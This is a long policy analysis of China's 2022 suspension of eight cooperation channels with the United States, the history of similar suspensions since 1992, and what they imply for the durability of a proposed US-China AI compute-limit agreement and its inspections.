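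Most of the delay came before the leaders reached an agreement. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, just over 15 months after the announcement. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they welcomed the return of counternarcotics cooperation and the military talks. The defence policy talks followed less than two months later, and the theatre commanders held their call almost ten months after the summit. Biden repeated the existing one-China policy when he met Xi, so if Beijing hoped to trade the channels for a change in that policy, there is no sign in the American account that it succeeded.

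Pelosi's visit is unlikely to explain the whole 18 months. Relations had begun to improve in Bali in November 2022, but the following February the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. Without that second quarrel, some channels might well have reopened in the first half of 2023.

#### Military talks

The breaks in the two yearly meetings are longer when measured from one meeting to the next. The defence policy talks had last taken place in September 2021, a gap of more than 27 months, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024). The maritime safety group's gap was almost as long, from mid-December 2021 to April 2024, when it met in Honolulu. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) describes that group as its main means of discussing operational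 safety directly with the Chinese military, and reports that the officers in Honolulu reviewed incidents from the previous few years. The meetings were a yearly series more than two decades old, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* (2024), so the officers would normally have reviewed such incidents annually.

Missing one meeting could also delay others. An American official told Breaking Defense that the defence policy talks usually begin by settling the details of planned exchanges before turning to policy (*Important step US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze*, 2024).

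The theatre commanders' talks took place on 9 September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* calls this the first direct conversation ever between the two countries' commanders for the South China Sea. The Chinese wording of August 2022 fits that account, because it cancels the arranging of a call. China may therefore have spent those 25 months delaying a new channel rather than suspending an existing one. *Theater commanders of Chinese, US militaries hold talks* (2024), in China's Global Times, presented the conversation as the last of four military mechanisms to return under the San Francisco agreement.

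#### Migrants, evidence and organised crime

The law enforcement channels came back gradually and with less publicity. On 30 March 2024, a small charter aircraft, of a type that usually seats 14, took some deportees to Shenyang. A flight with 116 people followed in late June. It was the first large flight in five years, according to ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years*, so large flights had stopped well before Pelosi's trip. By mid-November there had been three large flights in under six months, according to the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Conducts Removal Flight to the People's Republic of China* (2024), so the deportation channel was busier than when China suspended it.

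Work on transnational crime resumed through Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, and Alejandro Mayorkas, the US homeland security secretary. They met in Vienna on 18 February 2024 to discuss drugs and law enforcement (Xinhua, 2024). In a call that June, Wang named transnational crime as an area for deeper cooperation.

Of the suspended channels, legal assistance in criminal cases has the least certain return date. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024) reports that Wang spoke in September 2024 of results in "cooperation on individual cases", which might include legal assistance or might mean something narrower. The Diplomat predicted that suspending legal assistance would hurt Americans whom China had detained or barred from leaving. Three such people had come home in the autumn of 2021, when Beijing was more willing to discuss individual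 cases.

### Counternarcotics

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, caused most of the roughly 107,000 American overdose deaths in 2022. China had already made its largest concession on the drug in May 2019, when it placed all fentanyl-type substances under legal control. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States came from China. Since the 2019 controls, they have detected almost none arriving directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

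Chinese sellers adapted by supplying precursors, the chemicals from which Mexican cartels make the drug. Many precursors have legal uses, and China had not made them controlled chemicals. Stopping the trade therefore took more than a new regulation. Chinese police had to investigate companies in their own country, often using American information, and cooperation on these investigations had declined sharply.

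Some months before Pelosi's trip, Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies criminal groups at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs* (2022) that China had once arrested fentanyl traffickers on American tip-offs but had not acted on American indictments or intelligence since 2018. She later told a congressional committee, in Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024), that Beijing had lost all interest in meaningful cooperation by the end of 2021.

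The August 2022 suspension thus ended very little joint police work, but it closed the official channel for requesting help. Felbab-Brown says that for the next year and a half China deliberately failed to police the exporters and money launderers adequately at home. It is hard to tell how much of that failure was new, because China had been doing so little before.

#### Felbab-Brown's argument

Felbab-Brown argues that Beijing subordinates drug cooperation to its wider relationship with a country. It helps governments if it has or wants good relations with them, and refuses if relations are bad. Washington has tried to keep drug cooperation separate from the wider relationship. In *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, Felbab-Brown and Dews discuss the 2022 suspension, which she regards as China's "standard script".

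China and Australia, by comparison, set up a joint task force in 2015 that seized large shipments of methamphetamine and led to important arrests in both countries. Their cooperation later faded as relations soured. The drug trade had not gone away, so politics is the more likely cause.

Felbab-Brown also says that Beijing expected lower tariffs from Trump, and then less strategic competition from Biden, in return for the 2019 controls, and received neither. If so, China believed it had kept its side of a compensatory linkage and the United States had not. Washington wanted to keep drug control separate from other issues, so it understood the agreement differently. The example bargain would at least avoid that misunderstanding by putting the compensation in writing.

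Her forecasts have held up less well than her explanation. In Brookings' *China's role in the fentanyl crisis* (2023), Felbab-Brown thought cooperation was unlikely to improve unless relations warmed significantly, and doubted that sanctions and indictments would help. Eight months later China agreed to cooperate again. In her 2024 testimony, she credited this partly to Beijing's wish to stabilise relations, which fits her theory. She also credited tough American diplomacy, which included sanctions, indictments, an anti-drug coalition of nearly 100 countries that China declined to join, and China's addition to the American list of major drug-producing and transit countries. Pressure seems to have achieved more than she expected, but its effect is hard to isolate because both governments had by then grown tired of the hostility.

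#### What the working group restored

China also obtained a concession when Washington lifted sanctions on the Institute of Forensic Science, a Chinese police body it had penalised over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China warned pharmaceutical companies that it was enforcing export controls on precursors and closed some websites that sold them.

The joint working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Regular exchanges of intelligence resumed, and American officials told Felbab-Brown that China had begun to act on the intelligence they sent. China promised to control exports of pill presses, which traffickers use to make counterfeit tablets, and to cooperate against money laundering, both of which it had resisted for years. Representatives of Chinese banks, including the Bank of China, attended side meetings. China also started reporting drug data to United Nations agencies again.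 Through the group, China had agreed to more cooperation than it had suspended, but in April 2024 it had not yet carried out most of it.

Synthetic opioids killed 77,695 Americans between July 2022 and June 2023, almost exactly the first year of the suspension. This was the highest toll for any twelve months, but deaths had been rising for years and cooperation had collapsed before the suspension, so the peak should not be blamed on it. By 2025 the annual toll had fallen to about 37,393.

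The resumption also doesn't easily explain the decline, which began before the San Francisco summit. Prescott (2026), in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't*, discusses a study in *Science* that traced the decline to a shock in the supply of fentanyl. Seized fentanyl became less pure, seizures dropped, and Reddit users complained more about scarcity and quality. Deaths fell in Canada at the same time, which suggests a common cause, such as a disruption in the supply of Chinese precursors. Jeffrey Prescott argues that months of quiet diplomacy had already produced results before the two presidents met. He helped make the policy as a Biden official, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. If he is right, China was cracking down while its official suspension was still in force.

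Cooperation through the restored channel has continued despite a dispute over tariffs. In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and Beijing complained that American tariffs had dealt cooperation "a heavy blow". But in June 2025 China finished controlling every fentanyl precursor on the international list, and that November it restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America. It added further chemicals around Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September 2026. Felbab-Brown's theory explains the timing of those last steps better than the action in June 2025, when the tariff dispute was still unresolved. Liu (2026), in testimony to Congress, credits Biden with rebuilding the channels and Trump with making fentanyl a top bargaining issue, but finds that neither has produced a durable system of enforcement.

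### Climate

The climate channel had been much more active. Kerry and Xie Zhenhua had been meeting often, and Biden and Xi had endorsed their work about a week before the suspension, according to Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat, in Dialogue Earth's *Roundtable*. The two governments were about to launch the working group they had agreed on in Glasgow, and had planned meetings for September on methane, forests, clean energy and action by cities. The suspension stopped all of this. But Belinda Schäpe of the think tank E3G told the same outlet that the bilateral talks had made little progress since Glasgow.

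Wang Yi had warned a year earlier that climate cooperation could not survive in isolation from the wider US–China relationship. Kerry still disagreed, calling climate "the one area that should not be subject to interruption" (The Business Standard, 2022).

#### Eight e-mails and a meeting in Bali

The two envoys had known each other for about 25 years, and they stayed in touch. Kerry said he sent texts and e-mails that Xie did not answer. Xie said that they had exchanged eight e-mails during the suspension and that he had restarted the private talks, according to *US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*, a Bloomberg report that Air Freight News reprinted. Both accounts could be true if Xie answered some messages and ignored others. In early November 2022 they met unofficially at the United Nations climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, where Xie told reporters that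 unofficial exchanges had never stopped (S&P Global, 2022).

Friendship was not enough to restart the formal climate talks. Kerry had said in October that the two presidents would have to do that, as Schonhardt (2022) reported in *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November and agreed to "empower key senior officials" to deepen work on climate and other issues. When a reporter asked Kerry two days later whether formal talks had resumed, he answered, "Yes, we are talking" (CNN, 2022).

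By that measure, the break lasted a little over three months. But the working group did not start, and eight months after Bali the think tank CSIS found no visible progress. CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* dates the official restart to Kerry's July 2023 trip to Beijing, which would make the break more than 11 months long. The trip ended without a joint statement or a commitment to revive the working group.

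The envoys reached an agreement at Sunnylands, an estate in California, where they negotiated from 4 to 7 November 2023. The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) put the working group into operation and began technical cooperation on methane. Both countries also said that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. They published the statement on 14 November, a day before the San Francisco summit and 15 months after the suspension. The planned work took about five times as long to restart as permission to talk had taken to return. The working group met in Washington the following May.

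#### Whether emissions policy changed

The suspension of climate talks appears to have had little effect on either country's emissions policy. Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate and energy law in American history, on 16 August 2022, eleven days after the suspension. China kept building solar and wind farms fast enough to reach its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts about five years early, as Bland notes in *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*. Xi said in July 2023 that China itself would decide the path and pace of its climate action.

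China also approved more coal plants in 2022 than in any year since 2015. CSIS attributes the government's reliance on coal to domestic concerns, chiefly a heatwave that cut hydropower and caused power shortages. Those pressures would have existed without Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Methane is the most likely exception. China promised in Glasgow to produce a national plan to reduce methane emissions, but had not published one by July 2023. It released the plan in November 2023, the same week the Sunnylands talks ended. Beijing may have held the plan back for a diplomatic occasion, or its ministries may have taken two years to agree on rules that affect coal mines.

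Annual emissions are a crude measure of what climate diplomacy achieves. Li Shuo of Greenpeace pointed out that earlier talks between the US and China had helped bring about the Paris Agreement and contributed to China's decision to aim for carbon neutrality. Such results are large but rare, and nobody can know whether a working group that began in September 2022 would have led to another.

### What China left running

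China left trade talks off the list, although The Diplomat considered them arguably China's top priority in the relationship. The embassies stayed open, and Kirby said senior officials from the two countries were meeting regularly about the dispute. The presidents met in Bali 14 weeks after the visit.

The ministry's list of suspensions also omitted contact between defence ministers and between the two countries' most senior officers. That channel stayed open for about six months, and Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in Cambodia in November 2022. After the balloon incident, Beijing refused a call from Austin, and it later declined a formal meeting between him and Li Shangfu, a new defence minister who was under American sanctions. The Pentagon complained that China had denied or ignored its requests for contact at several levels. The American readout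 of the San Francisco summit listed "high-level military-to-military communication" among the channels to be restored, beside the talks that China had formally cancelled. The two top generals spoke in December 2023, and the defence ministers met in Singapore on 31 May 2024.

The most striking exception to the suspension was an audit inspection agreement that the two sides had not yet signed. American law requires auditors of companies listed in the United States to open their files to a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. For more than a decade, Beijing had refused to allow full inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrecy and sovereignty. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that would bar foreign companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years running, which put about 200 Chinese companies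 at risk of delisting.

On 26 August 2022, three weeks after China's Foreign Ministry announced the suspensions, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board signed an accord with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete, unredacted audit papers, and could interview and take testimony from the auditors' staff. The Chinese regulator described the arrangement more cautiously, saying that the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews.

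American staff still carried out the inspections in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, while most of the eight channels remained closed. In December the board announced that it had secured complete access for the first time.

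## When China suspends cooperation and when it does not

The audit accord suggests that Beijing chose its targets carefully in August 2022, but a single episode cannot show how often it suspends cooperation or whether it usually goes that far. China and the United States have quarrelled over Taiwan many times since the end of the Cold War. One quarrel permanently ended a set of arms control talks, another cut a Chinese general's American tour short by five days, and some interrupted nothing.

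### Fifteen disputes since 1992

The best check for 1993 to 2014 is Shirley Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a chronology compiled for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) continues the record to the end of 2020. The rows for before 1993 and after 2020 are based mainly on press reports. Three of the disputes were not about Taiwan.

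| Date | Trigger | About Taiwan? | What China cut | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan | Yes | Five-power talks on arms transfers to the Middle East | Talks never resumed |
| May 1995 | American visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui | Yes | An air force commander's visit | 3 months until the next listed visit |
| April 1997 | Newt Gingrich's visit to Taiwan | Yes | No military contacts | None |
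| May 1999 | NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | No | Military contacts, and US Navy visits to Hong Kong | 8 months, and 4 for the ships |
| April 2001 | Collision of a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane | No | Nothing, though Washington limited military contacts | None |
| October 2008 | Arms package for Taiwan | Yes | Some military exchanges | 5 months |
| January 2010 | Arms package for Taiwan | Yes | Some military exchanges | 8 months, and almost 12 for the defence secretary's visit |
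| 2018 | Arms sale to Taiwan, and sanctions on a Chinese military department for buying Russian weapons | Partly | Some military exchanges | Unclear |
| August 2019 | Sale of 66 F-16s to Taiwan | Yes | No military contacts | None |
| August 2020 | US health secretary's visit to Taiwan | Yes | No military contacts | None |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Yes | Eight channels | Median of 18 months |
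| February 2023 | Shooting down of a Chinese balloon | No | Contact between defence chiefs | 10 months or more |
| July 2024 | Several arms sales to Taiwan | Officially | Nuclear arms control consultations | No known return |
| November 2024 | Arms sales of almost $2 billion | Officially | A defence ministers' meeting | One meeting |
| December 2025 | $11 billion arms package | Yes | Discussions about a Pentagon official's visit | Under 5 months |

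China had suspended cooperation before, but the August 2022 suspension was unusually long and broad. The earlier breaks with known end dates lasted three to eight months, apart from the wait for the defence secretary's visit. Before 2022, every cut in the table affected military contacts or arms control, so climate and drug cooperation were new targets.

### From the F-16 sale to the freeze of 2010

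When President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of F-16s to Taiwan in 1992, he said it would help maintain peace and did not change American commitments to China, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Bush Announces Sale of F-16 Aircraft to Taiwan, 1992* (1992). Beijing thought the sale broke a 1982 American promise to gradually reduce arms sales to the island. The Independent reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador and warned that China might walk out of arms control talks among the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Since the Gulf War, the five had been discussing how to reduce the flow of weapons to the Middle East.

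China carried out the threat within two weeks. However, it still took part in a separate, larger set of talks on arms control in the Middle East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*. Beijing may have chosen arms control partly because it had little else to suspend. Washington had already cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and did not restore them until late 1993.

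In August 1993, Beijing again threatened to end its arms control commitments, this time in a dispute unrelated to Taiwan. It was objecting to American sanctions over China's supply of missile parts to Pakistan (Los Angeles Times, *China Threatens to End Commitment to Arms Trade Curbs*).

The Lee Teng-hui case shows that a more severe crisis does not always bring a larger suspension. In May 1995 the Clinton administration granted Lee a visa to visit Cornell, his old university, and the Chinese military called its air force commander home from the United States. Kan lists no further visit until 31 August, when a Chinese general attended a war anniversary in Hawaii. The crisis peaked in March 1996, when Chinese missiles landed near Taiwan's two main ports and Washington sent two aircraft carriers. Yet the Pentagon's top health official was in China from 9 to 17 March and signed a memorandum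 on medical exchanges between the two militaries during the missile tests.

China apparently did not retaliate against Washington for Gingrich's trip a year later. Chinese warships had just made their first visit to a port on the American west coast, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff visited China that May. Jiang Zemin, China's president, was due in Washington for a summit in October, which may have given Beijing a reason for restraint.

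China's longest suspension of military contacts in the 1990s came after NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, and had nothing to do with Taiwan. The suspension lasted until the following January, but it was incomplete. Eleven days after the bombing, a Chinese delegation that included military officers visited an American air base to discuss air traffic control.

In 2001 it was the United States that restricted military contacts. After China detained the 24 crew members of the damaged surveillance plane for 11 days, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, allowed contacts only case by case. Two years passed between rounds of the main defence talks. President George W. Bush also approved submarines and destroyers for Taiwan that April, but few contacts remained for China to suspend, so its response is little evidence of how it usually reacts.

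A more regular cycle began in 2008. Bush and later Barack Obama each held back pending arms sales to Taiwan, then notified Congress of them all on one day. Critics whom Kan cites thought the delays encouraged Beijing to expect a change of policy and to demand more. After the October 2008 notification, a Pentagon official went to Beijing in December to restart exchanges but did not succeed until late February 2009. Meanwhile, the US and Chinese navies coordinated patrols against pirates off Somalia.

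The next arms package, in January 2010, led to a longer break. China declined to host Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, that summer, and received him only in January 2011, a week before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Kan thinks Beijing invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu, so its wish for a successful summit helped end this suspension, as it seems to have done in 2023. Throughout these years, Chinese officers complained about American surveillance flights and a US law restricting military contacts as well as arms sales.

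### Fewer suspensions, then more

In the years before January 2021, China seemed to be limiting military ties less often, according to the Congressional Research Service. It dated the latest case to 2018, when the arms sale coincided with the sanctions over Russian weapons. By that account, China did not limit military ties over the 2019 F-16 sale, worth about $8 billion, or the health secretary's visit in 2020. A safety meeting fell through in December 2020, but each side blamed the other.

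China may have had less to withhold. The Pentagon counted 41 military contacts with China in 2014 and no more than 20 in any year of Donald Trump's first term. In any case, a forecast based on this decline would have been badly wrong in August 2022.

In July 2024, China halted arms control consultations with the United States that had been held only once, the previous November. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, blamed continued arms sales to Taiwan and said talks could go on if Washington respected China's core interests. The State Department replied that the decision increased the risk of an arms race. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales, worth just over $1 billion in total, that Washington had announced since December 2023. China had reopened defence policy and maritime safety talks with the United States over the same period and kept them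 open in July, so this suspension was much narrower than the one in 2022.

In November 2024 Dong Jun, China's defence minister, declined to meet Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos, and Beijing again cited arms sales. An American official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had previously given sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as grounds for not talking (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Xi had met Joe Biden in Peru days before, and Biden had praised the regular contact between the two militaries. Whatever its motive, Beijing refused one meeting and did not disrupt the rest of the relationship.

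The $11 billion arms package of December 2025 was the largest ever for Taiwan, but it led to one of the smallest suspensions. Beijing stopped discussing a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to a Financial Times report that Taiwan News summarised. Military safety and policy talks continued under Trump, Shattuck notes, and the two presidents met three times in 2026.

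China then began withholding meetings to gain leverage before an arms sale rather than to punish one afterwards. In May 2026 it reportedly told Washington that it could not approve Colby's trip until Trump had decided on another package, worth $14 billion. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, as 德正 (2026) noted for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service. Trump was already holding a major package "in abeyance", according to Doshi in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*. If a threat of this kind works, Beijing gives up nothing and there is no suspension to count.

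### A rough frequency

Twelve of the fifteen disputes were wholly or partly about Taiwan. China cut something in nine of them, but in three of those it cut only a single visit or meeting. In the other six (1992, 2008, 2010, 2018, 2022 and July 2024), it interrupted a standing channel or a wider set of exchanges. A reasonable central estimate is therefore that half of prominent disputes over Taiwan lead to a suspension that could matter to a compute deal. With only twelve cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 25% to 75%.

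The true share is probably below half, because people remember the disputes that led to a suspension and forget the rest. Counting three of the four arms sales before July 2024 as separate disputes that led to nothing would reduce the share to six in fifteen, or 40%. Adding every small sale since 1992 would reduce it much further. The estimate could also be too low, because Kan's chronology covers military contacts and China may have quietly cut other cooperation in 1997.

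The rate over time is more useful for judging a deal that has to last. China suspended cooperation six times in about 34 years, or once every five or six years. If suspensions occurred at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years would be 1 − e<sup>−1.75</sup>, or about 83%. Uncertainty in the rate alone gives a range of 47% to 98%. Suspensions have become more common, with five of the six occurring since the start of 2008. Using only those years raises the ten-year chance to 93%, but choosing the period after seeing the data exaggerates the result.

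A compute deal as long as Plan A would therefore probably have to survive at least one suspension of some form of cooperation. It is much less certain whether China would suspend the deal itself. In the six cases, China restricted military contacts four times and arms control talks twice, and it never suspended trade talks. Two arms control cases in 34 years imply about a 44% chance of at least one such case in ten years, with an interval from 7% to 88%. That range is almost too wide to use, and it may also be too low, since the two governments had no arms control talks for Beijing to suspend during much of the period.

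### The AI talks so far

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their access to it. Six months later in Peru, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That same week, Dong refused to meet Austin because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so the two countries reached at least one agreement on AI during a dispute over Taiwan.

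No second round followed under Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026, but had announced few details by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By then concern had grown in both countries about the American company Anthropic's Mythos model, which was released in April and was unusually good at cyberattacks. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that talking would help Washington learn about China's progress, its weaknesses and even how to exploit them. This gives Washington a good reason to want the talks, but it might make Beijing more cautious about them.

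Shattuck warned in August 2026 that AI could be the next subject Beijing linked to Taiwan. He argued that because the Trump administration wanted an AI dialogue, the talks were at "immense risk of suspension" if Washington or any American politician acted in support of Taiwan. When China cancelled an order of Czech pianos over Taiwan, he noted, the makers could find other buyers, but an AI dialogue has no substitute. He also thought the technology was moving too fast for either country to wait years for talks to resume, as they had after 2022.

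Within weeks, Beijing did something close to what Shattuck feared. It told Washington it would cancel Xi's White House visit if the United States approved new arms sales first, according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom also described China as cooperative. Trump badly wanted the summit before the midterm elections. It went ahead on 24 September and launched the AI dialogue, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) records. The threat was not aimed at AI, but carrying it out would at least have delayed the dialogue.

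Four days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that their governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent made it during economic talks in New York, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented mainly as a discussion of trade. Linking the AI channel to trade talks may give it some protection, because Beijing has consistently left trade talks alone in disputes over Taiwan, but it could also expose the channel to quarrels over tariffs.

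Trump and Xi accepted the alert system at the summit, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

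The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November kept the dialogue going. According to Xinhua, Xi asked Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The AI channel has not yet faced a serious test. It was barely two months old at the time of the meeting, and Washington had not approved the $14 billion package while Xi was deciding whether to take part.

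### Four explanations for what Beijing cuts

**Value to Washington.** Shattuck's view that Beijing cancels what will hurt the United States more fits most of the cases in the table. It would explain why Beijing suspended climate and fentanyl cooperation in 2022, threatened a summit that Trump wanted, and left trade alone. The reasoning becomes circular, however, if the only evidence that Washington valued something is that Beijing cut it. A better test is which side asks to restore a channel, and in 2008 and 2009 the Pentagon asked to restore military contacts. Kan reports a worry in Washington that American officials gave the Chinese military leverage by valuing these contacts so highly, and mentions the option of making fewer eager requests. But American officials admitted to Robertson that the military talks accomplish little in themselves, so Washington may need them less than its requests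 suggest.

**Ease of restoration.** China may suspend the kinds of cooperation that are easiest to restore. It can cancel a general's visit in May and approve another in August without renegotiating anything. Such cuts make up much of the table, and they let Beijing choose when to resume and ask for something in return. This explanation fits the larger cases less well. The five-power talks never resumed, and the climate working group took 15 months to start. Beijing may have misjudged how easy these would be to restore, or it may have cared more about other things.

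**A wish to leave anyway.** Taiwan may have been only part of the reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the US in July 2024. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, notes that Lin Jian also complained of a damaged political atmosphere. The November 2023 meeting had disappointed both sides. The Americans wanted to learn more about China's nuclear forces and felt they had learned nothing new, while the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". After an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts in Shanghai four months later, one long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost heart".

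Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks such opinions very likely reached China's leaders and influenced their decision. This is a plausible inference, but still an inference. He also notes that China sent 17 people to Shanghai, plus a group of young scientists, and insisted on a session for the younger scholars. This suggests that the government had not given up on arms control altogether.

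Other cases offer some support for this explanation. Joint drug investigations had nearly stopped before China suspended them in 2022, and the Chinese military had tried for years to shift the maritime safety meetings from safety to planning naval exercises. Climate is the clearest exception, because the two envoys were preparing new work when Beijing suspended their talks. The explanation may be better at predicting how long a suspension lasts than what Beijing suspends. The two sets of talks that are not known to have resumed, suspended in 1992 and July 2024, might have limited China's weapons or exports, or made its nuclear forces more visible. Two cases are weak evidence, but a compute cap would also limit China and require it to reveal more.

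The events of 2022 suggest that a binding agreement would be no safer from suspension than an informal one. Most of what China suspended consisted of dialogues and visits that no treaty required, but it also stopped maritime safety meetings held under a 1998 agreement between the two defence ministries, and legal assistance in criminal cases under an agreement in force since 2001. It did not withdraw from either agreement. The audit accord survived, though probably more because of the threat of delisting than because it was signed. The two countries have never had a bilateral treaty limiting weapons, so nobody knows whether China would treat one differently.

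The best explanation for which channels Beijing suspends is how much Washington values them. How long a channel stays closed seems to depend more on Beijing's own interest in it. Neither factor explains why Beijing suspended almost nothing in some disputes. Timing may be part of the reason, since Beijing was preparing for a summit after Gingrich's visit and again in 2026.

### How Beijing treats other countries

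China has been much more willing to use trade against smaller countries. After Lithuania and Taiwan opened unofficial diplomatic offices in each other's capitals, China boycotted Lithuanian goods, removed Lithuania from its customs system and pressured Germany to make Lithuania change course. Lithuania found other markets instead. In what Shattuck calls a compromise, China agreed in 2026 to reopen its diplomatic office there under a chargé d'affaires, a rank below ambassador.

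China treated Japan, a far larger economy, in a similar way. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and again stopped imports of Japanese seafood.

The United States has done much more for Taiwan than either country, yet China has not suspended trade talks with it over Taiwan. The most likely reason is that the United States can do more damage in return. If so, China considers how much a suspension would hurt China as well as the other side.

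## Which parts of a compute deal a crisis could interrupt

If Beijing considers its own losses before it suspends anything, some parts of a compute deal would be much safer than others. Under the example bargain, a Chinese government that wanted to protest could cancel a meeting, turn inspectors away, ignore a call or break the compute limit itself, and it would lose far more from some of these acts than from others. Washington also controls one part of the deal, the payments it makes. The entries in the table are inferences from past cases.

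| Part | Who would probably interrupt it | What that government would lose | How soon the other would notice | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Either, by installing more chips than it may hold | The other's restraint, and probably the whole deal | Weeks or months for a large data centre, perhaps never for a small one | Iran's breach of its nuclear limits from 2019 |
| Verification | China, by refusing entry to inspectors | Its own inspections in the United States, if Washington retaliates | The same day | Russia's halt to nuclear inspections |
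| Payments | United States | Chip sales, and its main means of rewarding China for compliance | Days for chips and models, longer for tariffs | The reversals on Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026 |
| Consultative commission | China | Its say over counting rules and the ceiling | When China declines to fix a date | The maritime safety meetings that China cancelled in 2022 |
| Incident line | China, by not answering | Early warning of an American accident | At the next call | The call China refused after the balloon incident in 2023 |

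### Meetings, calls and inspections

The consultative commission would be the easiest part for China to interrupt. China would only have to avoid agreeing to a meeting date, and it could return whenever it liked. A longer absence would hurt it more, though, because the commission decides how many H100s a new chip counts as and when the compute ceiling rises. China would probably need both decisions more than the United States, since it would have new chip designs to register and less compute to work with. During a long boycott, it might install a new chip and apply its own conversion rate, which Washington could easily mistake for cheating.

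Beijing has less reason to cut the incident line, because each country would use it to warn the other about accidents. But Beijing refused Lloyd Austin's call in 2023 during the kind of emergency that hotlines are for. It is also hard to notice that a line has been cut, because a working line is silent too when there are no incidents to report.

Stopping inspections would do more harm and be almost as easy. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A host government could end that access in a day by cancelling visas. The cameras might keep recording after the inspectors left, but the host could unplug them.

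Some checks would not need inspectors to visit. A chip could show its rough location by replying to servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Most such methods are years from being ready, so a deal signed soon would depend heavily on inspectors, who are the people a crisis could most easily remove.

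### Why exceeding the quota is a graver act

Meetings and inspections need repeated consent. Officials have to issue each visa, agree to each date and grant access to each site, so they can suspend the arrangement by withholding approval. Nothing physical changes, and the arrangement can restart as soon as relations improve. A government can also hide its motive for a while by calling a meeting "postponed" or blaming a technical problem.

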